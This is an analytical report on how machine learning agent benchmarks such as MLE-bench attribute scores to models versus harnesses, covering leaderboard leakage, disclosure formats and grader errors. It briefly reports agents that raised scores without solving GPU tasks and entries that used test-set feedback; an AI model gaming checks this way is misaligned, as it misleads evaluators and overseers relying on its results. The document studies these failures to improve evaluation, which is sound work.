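The small context may also have favoured MLEvolver, whose main strength is fitting more history into limited space. GLM 5.2 accepts a million tokens of context. When Brilliantov and colleagues limited it to 64,000 in Malena, its medal rate on ten difficult competitions fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

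The more serious gap is that Tam and colleagues did not test a strong general assistant. They explain that Claude Code and Codex do many rounds of work in a single session, which makes it hard to define an "attempt" consistently across agents. That problem is real, but without such a test, the comparison with AIDE and OpenEvolve cannot show whether purpose-built agents are still ahead. An assistant would have been a demanding baseline. In Du and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-5.5, running in Codex without seeing its scores, won 15 medals on the same 22 competitions, one fewer than MLEvolver.

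*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent rewrote the code of a research harness, a simplified version of AIDE. The system tested each new version on a set of tasks and kept it if it did better than the last. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final version matched or beat the company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, on four outside benchmarks, including MLE-bench.

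It also cheated less on a separate set of GPU programming tasks, where the share of runs that raised their score without solving the problem fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent. A better harness can therefore have benefits that a medal rate does not measure.

These MLE-bench results compare AIDE agents with other AIDE agents, so they also leave out general assistants. But Srikanth and colleagues' way of setting budgets would solve Tam and colleagues' problem. While selecting new versions, they gave every agent the same dollar budget per task to cover both the model and running its code. Researchers could give MLEvolver and Claude Code the same model and dollar budget, and let each divide its work into any number of attempts.

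## How attribution changes conclusions about capability

Matched experiments are rare and expensive, so most people judge progress by the top of a public leaderboard. The best medal rate on MLE-bench's 75 competitions rose from 17.1% in October 2024, achieved by AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, to 77.8% in February 2026, achieved by Disarray. A reader could easily conclude that language models had become more than four times as good at machine learning engineering in sixteen months.

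### What the top score measures

Disarray's entry is marked for known leakage because its team reported that the agent received test-set feedback. LoongFlow, in second place with 62.7%, has the same mark. MLEvolve and PiEvolve share the best unmarked score in the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, 61.3%, or 46 competitions. If the series ends at that score, the rise shrinks from 60.7 points to 44.2.

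Feedback could explain much of the 16-point gap between Disarray and those two agents, though perhaps not all of it, since Disarray also combined four models. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a research agent from Meta, cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. An agent that also uses test scores to guide its search could gain more.

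### Matched entries

The remaining 44 points combine the effects of better models, better harnesses, faster GPUs and prepared knowledge. Comparing entries that share a model or a harness helps to separate these effects.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | AIDE, 24 hours, OpenAI's machines | 8.6% to 17.1% | +8.5 |
| o1-preview to GPT-5 | R&D-Agent, but 24 hours became 12 | 22.4% to 35.1% | +12.7 |
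| AIDE to R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 24 hours | 17.1% to 22.4% | +5.3 |
| ML-Master to InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | 29.3% to 36.4% | +7.1 |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.0 to Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 12 hours became 24 | 38.7% to 59.6% | +20.9 |
| 12 hours to 24 | PiEvolve and its models | 52.0% to 61.3% | +9.3 |

AIDE's two entries give the cleanest comparison because OpenAI ran both under the same conditions. Changing only the model roughly doubled the medal rate.

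R&D-Agent's gain with GPT-5 is larger, and it probably understates the effect of the model, since the later run had half the time. It may also understate it because the agent often failed to produce a valid submission. Among its results for other agents, *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists R&D-Agent with GPT-5 as producing one in only 53.3% of competitions. The agent won medals in about two thirds of those. Something other than the quality of its predictions, perhaps the shorter time limit or a fault in the harness, kept it from competing in the rest. The developers may also have changed R&D-Agent between the two entries, which appeared in May and September 2025.

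The 21-point gap between harnesses running Gemini 2.5 Pro is the weakest comparison in the table, because the auditor flagged Famou-Agent's entries in March 2026 for apparent test-set feedback. Without those entries, the only Gemini 2.5 Pro results left are from two versions of MLE-STAR-Pro, which scored 38.7% after 12 hours and 44.0% after 24. The gap shrinks to about five points, and the extra time could account for all of it.

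The matched pairs account for part of the rise. The score increases by 5.3 points from AIDE to R&D-Agent, both with o1-preview, and by another 12.7 when R&D-Agent uses GPT-5 instead. No matched pair covers the last 26.2 points, from R&D-Agent with GPT-5 to MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro. The leaderboard therefore provides good evidence that newer models raised scores and some evidence that newer harnesses did, but over half of the rise cannot be assigned to either.

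### Why the order of the steps matters

Even the 18 points that the chain does cover have no unique division. Suppose someone replaces an old model $M_0$ and an old harness $H_0$ with $M_1$ and $H_1$. If the model changes first, the harness gets credit for $B(M_1,H_1)-B(M_1,H_0)$. If the harness changes first, it gets credit for $B(M_0,H_1)-B(M_0,H_0)$. The two amounts differ by

$$I = B(M_1,H_1)-B(M_1,H_0)-B(M_0,H_1)+B(M_0,H_0),$$

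which is zero only if the new harness helps both models equally.

The difference can be very large. Brilliantov and colleagues ran matched tests of Gemma 4 31B and GLM 5.2, each in both MLEvolve and Malena. Moving from Gemma 4 31B in MLEvolve to GLM 5.2 in Malena raised the medal rate from 22.2% to 62.5%.

| Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the harness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 22.2% to 39.2%: +17.0 | 39.2% to 62.5%: +23.3 | +40.3 |
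| Harness first | 17.8% to 62.5%: +44.7 | 22.2% to 17.8%: −4.4 | +40.3 |

In one account, the harness contributes more than half of the gain, and in the other it slightly lowers the score. Both are arithmetically correct. Averaging the two orders gives about 31 points to the model and 9 to the harness. That average is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it poorly predicts whether changing the harness would help someone who already has one of the two models.

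The chain from AIDE to GPT-5 on the leaderboard has to pass through R&D-Agent with o1-preview, because nobody submitted AIDE with GPT-5. This means the harness changes first and the model second. If AIDE with GPT-5 had scored 30%, changing the model first would give almost the same answer, with 12.9 points for the model and 5.1 for the harness. If it had scored 20%, the model would get 2.9 points and the harness 15.1.

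The same problem affects the whole board. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut trusted the split only for runs in which models and harnesses overlapped. The same filter removes every entry from the April copy of the MLE-bench board. No two models both appear in the same two harnesses, so we cannot use the board to tell how large $I$ is for any pair.

Hardware is a third change, and three changes can be made in six orders. According to the auditor, only one entry from outside OpenAI used the default machine, so R&D-Agent's lead over AIDE may partly reflect a different computer. Readers can't correct for this by assuming that faster machines help every harness equally. AIRA2 runs eight workers at once, each with its own H200 GPU, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that it runs about eight times as many experiments as with one worker. An agent that runs one program at a time would leave most of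 those GPUs idle.

On a set of 30 competitions, AIRA2 beat an average of 81.5% of human entrants in 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the best published rival. Those 24 hours amount to 192 GPU-hours, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues show that AIRA2 was already ahead after three hours, or 24 GPU-hours. They also held back a fifth of the training data for validation, which the rivals did not have to do. However, they took the rivals' scores from published results, so the comparison still includes differences in GPU type and model.

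Running time is just as hard to adjust for afterwards. Brilliantov and colleagues gave Malena different time limits and found that its results after the same number of hours depended on the limit it had been told. The result 12 hours into a 24-hour run therefore can't be used as the result of a 12-hour run.

### A new model behind a new harness

Papers on research agents often change the model and the harness together and credit the harness. For example, Du and colleagues ran MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro for 12 hours on an H200 and reached 65.3%, the highest score in their comparison. They took the other agents' results from the leaderboard or papers, and none of those agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table adds MLEvolve's leaderboard entry, which their comparison leaves out.

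| Agent | Model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve, in the paper | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 63.1% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 62.7% |
| MLEvolve, on the leaderboard | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 56.0% |

With the older Gemini model, MLEvolve scored below both AIBuildAI and MARS+. The version with the newer model scored four points higher, and its lead over AIBuildAI in the paper is 2.2 points. The newer model could account for the whole lead, although the developers may also have improved the harness between versions. MLEvolve's advantage over these systems may instead be speed, since it took half as long, but it also ran on one of the fastest GPUs on the leaderboard.

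Tests that keep the model fixed give Du and colleagues better evidence for their design. On MLE-bench Lite, the full system won medals in 18 of 22 competitions. It won 15 without its search method, 15 without its memory, and 16 without its flexible way of writing code. Each result appears to come from a single run, but the three runs behind MLEvolve's leaderboard entry work out to 17 or 18 medals each on Lite, so a loss of three is probably more than chance.

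Such tests show that each part helps MLEvolve, but not that MLEvolve is better than a different design, because a system built around a memory may do badly without one even if other designs don't need one. In Brilliantov and colleagues' matched runs, MLEvolve with GLM 5.2 scored 23 points below a single long session. Du and colleagues also ran MLEvolve with four models on eight tasks, and no model was best on every task. This is useful evidence that the harness works with different models, but it doesn't show how those models would have done in other harnesses.

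The missing experiment would run a strong rival agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same machine. Three 12-hour runs on Lite would take 792 GPU-hours, and Brilliantov and colleagues reasonably attribute the shortage of such reruns to cost rather than neglect. Researchers who cannot afford them can still narrow their claims. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) claims the best results only among open-source agents "under comparable settings", describes its standing against the wider leaderboard as competitive, and explains in an appendix how the evaluation set-ups differ.

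### Whether harnesses explain more than models

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, seems to support the papers that credit the harness. It uses HAL's records of accuracy and cost for 18 models and concludes that harnesses explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do.

They began with a regression that predicted accuracy, on a log-odds scale, from the benchmark and the cost of a run. It explained 52% of the variation, after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In some cases, they found that a harness written for a benchmark matched the accuracy of HAL's Generalist harness at a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that algorithmic progress makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so the best of these harness switches was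 equivalent to two years of that progress.

The result is narrower than "harnesses matter more than models". Stronger models usually cost more, so holding cost constant in the regression removes part of their advantage. The regression also lets harness effects fit the data more closely than model effects. Most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so their estimated effects could fit that benchmark exactly. Each model had a single estimated effect across all the benchmarks, so the regression could not represent a model that is good at programming and bad at web browsing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that much depends on using the Generalist harness as the baseline, and that specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

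Later work does not confirm the ranking. Bulut analyzed SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench and attributed by far the larger share to the model. Those benchmarks cover only programming and terminal work, and Bulut did not consider cost, so this does not refute the earlier result. But Hardy and colleagues could not find a clear difference even in HAL's own data. The cost claim also looks like an extreme case, since Liu and Han found much smaller differences between established coding assistants.

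Some evidence points the other way. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer service tasks. Changing the harness moved each model's score by three or four tasks, while the models' best scores differed by only one. But with one attempt at each task, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Gundlach and colleagues' second finding, that a change of harness can reorder models, has more support. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when both moved to another harness, close to the 50% expected by chance. Bulut also rejects the idea that model and harness effects simply add up on the coding benchmarks. Reversals were much rarer there, affecting two of 15 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, both with small gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* describes a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses on eight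 benchmarks, in which rankings stayed stable but score predictions got worse.

A change of harness can make the absolute scores useless but leave a comparison between models valid, so how much a reader needs to know about the system depends on what they are using the score to decide.

### Tracing the progress of models

Someone who wants to know how fast models are improving needs a series of results in which only the model changes. Each result needs to identify the exact model and harness version, and the time limit, hardware, outside knowledge and access to feedback need to stay the same. Otherwise, improvements from better harnesses and faster GPUs look like progress in models. Anyone who treats the rise from 17% to 78% on MLE-bench as a gain in ability is also counting the effect of a change in the test's rules.

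An old harness can also hide progress if it was built to compensate for the weaknesses of old models. GLM 5.2 beat Gemma 4 31B by 17 points in MLEvolve and by 45 in Malena, so an evaluator who used only MLEvolve would have seen less than half of the gap found in Malena.

A leaderboard can trace the progress of models quite well without a single permanent harness if enough models appear in several harnesses. Bulut removed every run in Terminus 2, the reference harness, from the Terminal-Bench data and estimated each model's ability from its other runs. For 25 models, these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2. Bulut suggests running every new model in a reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness, but MLE-bench has neither arrangement.

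The same design would show whether harnesses are improving. Brilliantov and colleagues cite a study by Sghaier and colleagues that tested 35 releases of programming harnesses with a fixed model and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench. Nobody has published a similar series for machine learning agents. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which varies models and harnesses independently on scientific tasks, notes that researchers rarely address directly how much of a gain comes from each.

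### Judging distance from a risk threshold

A company deciding whether its model is close to automating AI research has to compare the model's score with a fixed threshold. Stable rankings don't help with this, because a harness that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves the ranking unchanged but can put a dangerous model below the threshold.

Suppose a company required more safeguards at a medal rate of 50%. In Brilliantov and colleagues' matched runs, GLM 5.2 scored from 24.4% to 62.5% depending on the harness, and would have triggered the safeguards with four of the five harnesses. Scores also vary widely on software engineering tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

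For this use, the evaluators must disclose which harnesses they tried, how much time and hardware each one had, and how many attempts counted. They must also show that these resources resemble what the company's own researchers would use. A model tested on one small GPU may look harmless but could do much more in a harness like AIRA2 with eight large GPUs. Without these facts, the company may not notice that a low score reflects a weak test, and may release the model with too few safeguards.

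A high score can mislead as well. Someone who took Disarray's 77.8% as a measure of its models might call for restrictions because of a score the agent achieved with access to its test results. Even a medal rate achieved without such access is only indirect evidence of research ability, because Kaggle contests leave out much of research, such as choosing the question. AIRA2 ranked above four fifths of human entrants on Kaggle problems but exceeded the best published human result on only six of 20 research tasks in another benchmark, AIRS-Bench. A company could reasonably treat a high medal rate as a reason for closer tests, but it needs evidence from research tasks to judge whether an agent has crossed a threshold for automated research.

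### Choosing a system to deploy

A company that wants an agent for its own data cares about the whole system, so it has less need to separate the model from the harness. Gundlach and colleagues advise testing models in the harness people will use, and trying several harnesses only when the aim is to find the highest possible performance. Bulut gives buyers the same advice, because the fit between a model and a harness always has some effect.

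A buyer needs to know whether the tested system is available in the same form, including its prompts, helper models and stored knowledge. Otherwise the buyer may pay for access to Gemini 3 Pro because MLEvolve scored 61.3% with that model, then run it in a different harness and get a much worse result. The buyer also needs to know what hardware was used, since a harness that won medals with an H200 may not finish training on a cheaper GPU.

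Cost belongs in the same record, and it also depends on which model is paired with which harness. With GLM 5.2, Malena's model fees were far higher than AiScientist's. With Kimi K3, whose output costs more than four times as much as GLM 5.2's, Brilliantov and colleagues found that MLEvolve was the most expensive of four agents because it generates a lot of new text. A company that compared harness costs using one model could therefore choose a needlessly expensive harness for another.

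A buyer who relies on an average over all competitions can also end up paying for ability they don't need. On the five easiest competitions in Brilliantov and colleagues' set, all four agents they compared came close to the best possible result within 24 hours. Malena's advantage was largest on problems of moderate difficulty. For routine work, price and speed may therefore be better reasons to choose an agent than its medal rate.

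A single score also doesn't show how much the running time matters. With GLM 5.2, most of the improvement came in the first five to ten hours, although AiScientist caught up only near the end. Halving the run would save at least $12 in GPU rental, more than the difference in model fees between Malena and AiScientist. To see when the improvement came, a buyer would need scores at several time limits, and PiEvolve is the only agent in the April copy of the leaderboard with results for the same models at two time limits.

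## What a benchmark record should contain and how it can be checked

Buyers, researchers tracing the progress of models and companies judging a risk threshold need different facts about a run, and current leaderboards leave out many of them. Several groups have proposed standard disclosure lists, but most had coding agents in mind, so their lists can omit conditions that matter more on MLE-bench, such as hardware, outside knowledge and the rule for choosing a final submission.

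### The Harness Card

The Harness Card that Zhang and colleagues propose describes the harness in seven layers.

| Layer | What the submitter discloses | What this could show on MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Whether the agent could browse the web, and how long it had |
| Tool | Tools, their descriptions and error messages | Whether it could search for pretrained models |
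| Context | Context limit, summarising, retrieval, stored memory | Whether it kept lessons from earlier competitions |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, delegation, stopping rule | Whether a fixed search or the model chose the next experiment |
| Observability | Logs, traces and checkpoints | Whether anyone could later find out what scores the agent saw |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checking, tests | Whether the harness caught badly formatted submissions |
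| Governance | Permissions, secrets, human approval | Which files and commands the agent could use |

The minimum list for these layers has more than 40 items. Zhang and colleagues' example card for the most elaborate harness in their experiment is much shorter, with one line per layer. The context line lists a limit of 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps and retrieval of the five most relevant ones. Their full specification of the same harness has 25 rows, and they consider that level of detail necessary to reproduce the experiment. The short card would help a reader see how two harnesses differ, but nobody could rebuild the harness from it because it omits details such as the rejection of empty patches.

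Even the minimum list has no item for the GPU, the harness's version number, the rule for choosing a final submission or access to test scores. Its "final patch validation" item covers whether an answer is acceptable, not how the agent chose it. A team could mention its GPU under execution and its access to test scores under tools, but it could also leave both out and still answer every item truthfully.

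Zhang and colleagues also want submitters to report how often an agent recovers within one, three, five and ten steps of an error. They have not yet calculated this for their own runs. On MLE-bench, one step might list the files in a folder and the next might train a model for three hours, so recovery time in hours would be more informative.

### A file for every run

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with a practical problem. Two reports gave scores about ten points apart for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, and after an afternoon of reading they still didn't know which to cite. They designed a file that a harness can write automatically at the end of a run, with five groups of fields:

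- **Benchmark identity:** version, subset, number of tasks and version of the grader.
- **Harness:** name, version, tools, stopping rule, system prompt or a hash of it, and a digest of the container image.
- **Inference settings:** model, provider, sampling settings, attempts per task and run date.
- **Cost:** tokens, tool calls, time and dollars.
- **Failures:** how many tasks failed for each kind of reason.

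A digest is a code calculated from the contents of the software image, so it changes whenever the software does, whereas a tag such as "latest" can point to different software a year later. The run date helps identify which version of a model was used, since providers can replace models without notice.

These details would make an MLE-bench run easier to repeat, but the file has no field for hardware, outside knowledge or test-set feedback. If a team later released its prompt, a reader could use a hash to confirm that it was the real one, but the hash doesn't reveal whether the prompt contains tips for winning Kaggle competitions. A list of task names would also catch mistakes that a task count misses. Orze's run covered 22 competitions, the right number for MLE-bench Lite, but one of them was not in Lite.

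The failure categories would need changing too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's example file has counts for refusals, loops, tool errors, environment errors, timeouts and wrong final states. On MLE-bench, most competitions without a medal would be counted as wrong final states. Separating missing or invalid files from valid predictions that scored too low for a medal would be more useful. R&D-Agent's medal rate with GPT-5, for example, does not show how often the agent failed to produce a valid submission.

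*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a framework for judging claims that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, gives outside knowledge a more prominent place. It divides an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold and a "world reference", to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools and information. Its reporting template has four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. The framework would suit MLE-bench, where a prepared store of past solutions can matter as much as the search method. But the template's headings are so broad that submitters must decide how much detail to give. Under "budget", one team might write "24 hours" and another "24 hours on eight H200s".

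*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes publishing the records of runs together with the rule that turns them into a score. The choice of rule can change how methods rank. Among the five methods Brilliantov and colleagues compared, for example, Best-of-N ranked last when scored on the submissions the agents chose but second when scored on their best submissions.

### Formats already in use

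SWE-bench requires less. Each submission includes a metadata file that lists the model and harness, but not in any standard form. Bulut had to treat "claude-4-sonnet" and "claude-sonnet-4" as the same model, and removed version numbers from harness names to group related entries. Of the 166 runs analyzed, 34 had no named model, 23 used several models, and the other 109 had a single named model. On MLE-bench, such a file would identify an undisclosed model like Neo's but would not record most of what made other entries hard to compare.

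SWE-bench reports results better, because it publishes which tasks each submission solved. Liu and colleagues say this practice, which not all leaderboards follow, made their audit possible. The published results also exposed the two faulty files that Bulut removed, but Bulut could not check 127 of the original 168 runs this way because their metadata gave no score. Bulut recommends storing the reported score with every run and recording the model, harness version and number of attempts in a fixed format.

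Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has a more general format. According to its *Hub documentation*, a result needs only a dataset, a task and a value. The date, the dataset's revision and a link to the source are optional. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* adds an optional note for details such as "no-tools". A team could describe its harness and GPU in this note, but a leaderboard could not reliably sort or filter by free text.

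Storing these results by model is also a problem for agents. Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub* explains that scores sit in a model's repository and appear automatically on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. This credits each score to a model, so an agent such as Disarray, which combined four models from three companies, has no obvious repository for its score.

The table compares three of the formats on the facts that matter most for MLE-bench.

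| Fact about the run | Harness Card | Moghadasi and Ghaderi's file | Hugging Face's result file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | No | Yes | Model only, from where the file is stored |
| Harness | Detailed behaviour, but no version | Name, version, tools and prompt | Optional note |
| Hardware | No separate item | No | Optional note |
| Time limit | Yes | Yes | Optional note |
| Outside knowledge | Partly: network access, retrieval, memory | Partly: tools and prompt | Optional note |
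| Test-set feedback | No | No | Optional note |
| Choice of final submission | No | Partly: attempts and how the score combines them | Optional note |
| Exact tasks | No | Version, subset and number | Dataset and task; revision optional |
| Cost | No | Yes | Optional note |
| Run logs | A description of what exists | No | Optional link |

None of the three has a field for test-set feedback, which caused the main dispute on the MLE-bench leaderboard.

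Hugging Face's "verified" badge doesn't cover feedback either. A result earns the badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own servers with a particular open-source tool. EvalEval, a project that links Hugging Face scores to fuller records, shows a verified checkmark when an organisation submits data through its own account. Neither the badge nor the checkmark means that someone has inspected the harness.

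Hugging Face's newest guidance, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), is for people who build benchmarks. It recommends starting from existing tasks and tools so that more effort can go into expertise and validation. A Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes the guide's worked example, in which agents fit curves to measurements of graphene. Before running any model, Ghosh and colleagues tried to cheat their own grader. A script that read off the height of each peak without fitting a curve got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so they added a check on the fitted values. The equivalent test for MLE-bench would be to submit predictions based only on the leaked field in *random-acts-of-pizza* and see whether they win a medal.

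The same example shows why a record should include logs. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 attempts. It left no result file in 11 of them and fit the curves wrongly in the other two. Both kinds of failure received the same score, but a different harness might fix the missing files.

### How much published papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used their five groups to score twelve papers that introduced benchmarks. For each group, a paper received 0 for no disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure or 1 for full disclosure, and its overall score was the average. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older papers on benchmarks without agents. The agent papers did worst on cost, where all eight scored 0. They averaged 0.44 on the harness, and none gave a digest of its container image.

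These figures come from one auditor who read each paper once, and at least one score is wrong. The web version of the MLE-bench paper failed to load, so the auditor scored it from the abstract and the repository, giving it 0 for cost and 0.30 overall. But the paper reports token counts, which earn full marks for cost under the audit's rules. Its overall score should therefore have been 0.50, which would raise the average for agent papers to 0.40.

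The auditor also seems to have applied the rules unevenly. The SWE-bench paper got half marks for inference settings and the AgentBench paper got full marks, although both reported the sampling method and number of attempts and neither named the software that ran the open models. The scores are therefore approximate, but small corrections like these would not change the overall pattern.

A bigger limitation is that the audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, not the results other teams later submitted. For MLE-bench, the March 2026 audit of leaderboard entries is more relevant, and it found complete code for only about half of them. Independent results could partly make up for missing details, but they are rare. The Korean summary cites a study in which 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source.

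### Complete records can still be wrong

The HAL leaderboard comes close to disclosing the model, harness, cost and full logs, but Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, still found three serious errors in it. Liu used only the published files and did not run any agents.

The largest error concerned TAU-bench Airline, in which agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL had run nine models in both its Generalist harness and Tool-Calling, a harness written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the Generalist harness scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader would naturally attribute this gap to the use of a general agent.

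The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's. TAU-bench grades an attempt only when the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited before either happened, and HAL recorded those attempts as failures.

If $g$ is the share of attempts that the grader saw, an agent's true success rate is

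$$A = g\,a_g + (1-g)\,a_u,$$

where $a_g$ and $a_u$ are the success rates on the graded and ungraded attempts. HAL's published score in effect set $a_u$ to zero. When Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which means that roughly a quarter of them had succeeded. The gap between the two harnesses became a tie.

Much of this correction comes from tasks where the agent only had to read the database. TAU-bench passes those attempts if the database is unchanged, even if the agent did little. It had applied the same lenient rule to Tool-Calling, so the corrected comparison is fair. On tasks that required a change to the database, the Generalist's score still rose from 28% to 33%. It remained behind Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, mostly by small margins, so the evidence supports a tie better than a win for either harness.

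The costs HAL reported were also unreliable. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for the outer function and once for the request inside it, and HAL added both to the total. The reported token use was exactly double the correct figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, the leaderboard lists $149.98 for a run of Claude Opus 4.1 that cost $74.99. Because the doubling depended on the harness and the provider, it could make one harness look more expensive than another. Gundlach and colleagues based their price-performance estimates on HAL's records, so this may have affected some of their results, although a factor of two is much smaller than the hundredfold differences they reported.

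The third error was in the logs. To find the correct final state of the database, the grader ran the reference solution in the same environment as the agent, which added those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records, so anyone using these records to study how the agents worked would have mistaken some of the grader's actions for the agent's. In 58 of the records, the agent used no tools, but the record contained the whole reference solution.

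Liu found a different problem in τ²-bench, a newer customer-service benchmark whose maintainers let people regrade old runs with new software. In the banking tasks, a correct and announced update moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the telecom tasks, the software misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without raising an error. The promised second version of MLE-bench will create the same risk while older results are still in use, although its planned version column would show which scores are comparable.

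Liu reported the three errors to HAL's maintainers on 3 September 2026, and by 7 October they had reproduced all three and added warnings to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound. But by early November HAL's maintainers had not recalculated the costs, and the published files still contained the errors. The maintainers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to the reports sent to them by then. Liu's first analysis also missed 73 graded attempts and needed a correction, so auditors should publish their code too.

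Liu proposes five inexpensive checks:

- Report the share of attempts that the grader actually scored.
- Count each model call once, and show the ratio between the total for all logged calls and the total for outer calls only. A ratio of two would reveal double counting.
- Label each logged action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.
- Record the grader's version, and publish the changes whenever it regrades old runs.
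- Put a list of known errors inside the downloadable files, since people who copy the data may never see a warning on a website.

MLE-bench is less prone to the first error because it grades a file after the run, regardless of the agent's last message. Labels on logged actions would be especially useful there because they could show whether the agent, the harness or the maintainers had called the grader, which was the main unanswered question about Cobra.

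### What disclosure costs

Teams can produce most of a record with little work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi needed only about 30 lines of code per harness to make two open-source agents write their file. *agent-eval*, a tool for submitting results, reads token use from the logs and calculates the cost, so teams don't have to estimate it. According to Hugging Face's *Agent Traces*, teams can upload raw logs from Claude Code, Codex and Pi without converting them. Developers of other harnesses can use the simple format described in Hugging Face's *Session Traces Format*, which includes the harness's name in the first line. Teams would still have to remove passwords and private data before publishing their logs.

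Rerunning an agent takes far more resources than checking its paperwork. Few maintainers could repeat three full passes for every entry, but most could rerun three competitions chosen at random, which would take 72 GPU-hours, or 1.3% of the compute for three full passes. Three competitions are too few to confirm a medal rate, but they are enough to check whether the agent receives test scores and whether the stated hardware and time limit are plausible.

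A third party could also host the runs. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes testing six open models on a difficult engineering benchmark with the sandboxes, grading and logs all on Hugging Face's servers. Outside hosting makes it harder for a team to alter the conditions or the logs. On MLE-bench, however, someone would have to pay for a GPU for up to a day per competition.

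Commercial secrecy is a better reason than cost for leaving some details out. A company that sells a research agent may regard its prompts, search code and store of machine learning advice as the product. Its hardware, running time and access to test scores are much less sensitive, so a leaderboard can reasonably require everyone to report them. Chlebus explains in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations* that NVIDIA goes further and publishes its prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules with its Nemotron models. This shows that a large company can do so, but a start-up whose only product is a harness has more to lose.

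A company could instead show its code and logs to the maintainers in confidence and publish a hash of each file. If a dispute arose later, the hashes would show whether the company had changed the files. A secure computing environment might also let maintainers run a secret harness without seeing its code. The Korean summary mentions a Google DeepMind pilot in which such an environment hid the test questions from the model's owner and the model's weights from the tester.

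It would not fully solve the problem on MLE-bench. Many of the hidden test sets come from training data that Kaggle has already published, so a team could rebuild the answers and store them in its harness. To rule this out, maintainers would need new competitions with private data. Until then, a secret harness can appear on the leaderboard, but readers have less reason to trust its score.

### An example record

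The record below is for one pass over MLE-bench Lite. The agent "Heron", its models and all the results are invented. "Required" means a team must complete the field to enter the main ranking. The last column gives the best available evidence for each answer.

| Field | Invented entry | Status | Checkable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and grader | MLE-bench version 1; names of all 22 Lite competitions attached; grader commit 3f9a2c | Required | Logs |
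| Models and their roles | Model A, October 2026 release, high reasoning effort, writes the code; Model B reads program output | Required | Logs |
| Harness | Heron 0.9.2; software image digest attached; one session with a clock tool and no search rule | Required | Code |
| Hardware | One A100 GPU with 80 GB, 12 processor cores, 144 GB of memory | Required | Logs |
| Time | Limit of 24 hours per competition; 497 hours used in total | Required | Logs |
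| Outside knowledge in the run | No web access; library of pretrained models; three files of general advice | Required | Code |
| Model's training on these competitions | Unknown | Required, but "unknown" is allowed | Trust |
| Development on this benchmark | Compared four versions of the harness on ten competitions, two of them in Lite | Required | Trust |
| Test-set feedback | None; format checker only; grading on another machine after the run | Required | Code |
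| Choice of final submission | Best score on a fixed fifth of the training data | Required | Code |
| Runs started and reported | Three started, three reported; this is the second | Required | Trust |
| Result | 21 valid submissions; 13 medals out of 22 (59.1%) | Required | Logs |
| Reasons for missing a medal | Eight valid submissions below bronze; one missing file | Optional | Logs |
| Model use | 310 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens; each call counted once | Required | Logs |
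| Model fees | $268 at list prices | Optional | Logs |
| Full logs and code | Maintainers have both; public copy omits the advice files | Required for maintainers, optional for the public | Logs |
| Public availability | Harness available to download; both models available to paying customers | Optional | Code |

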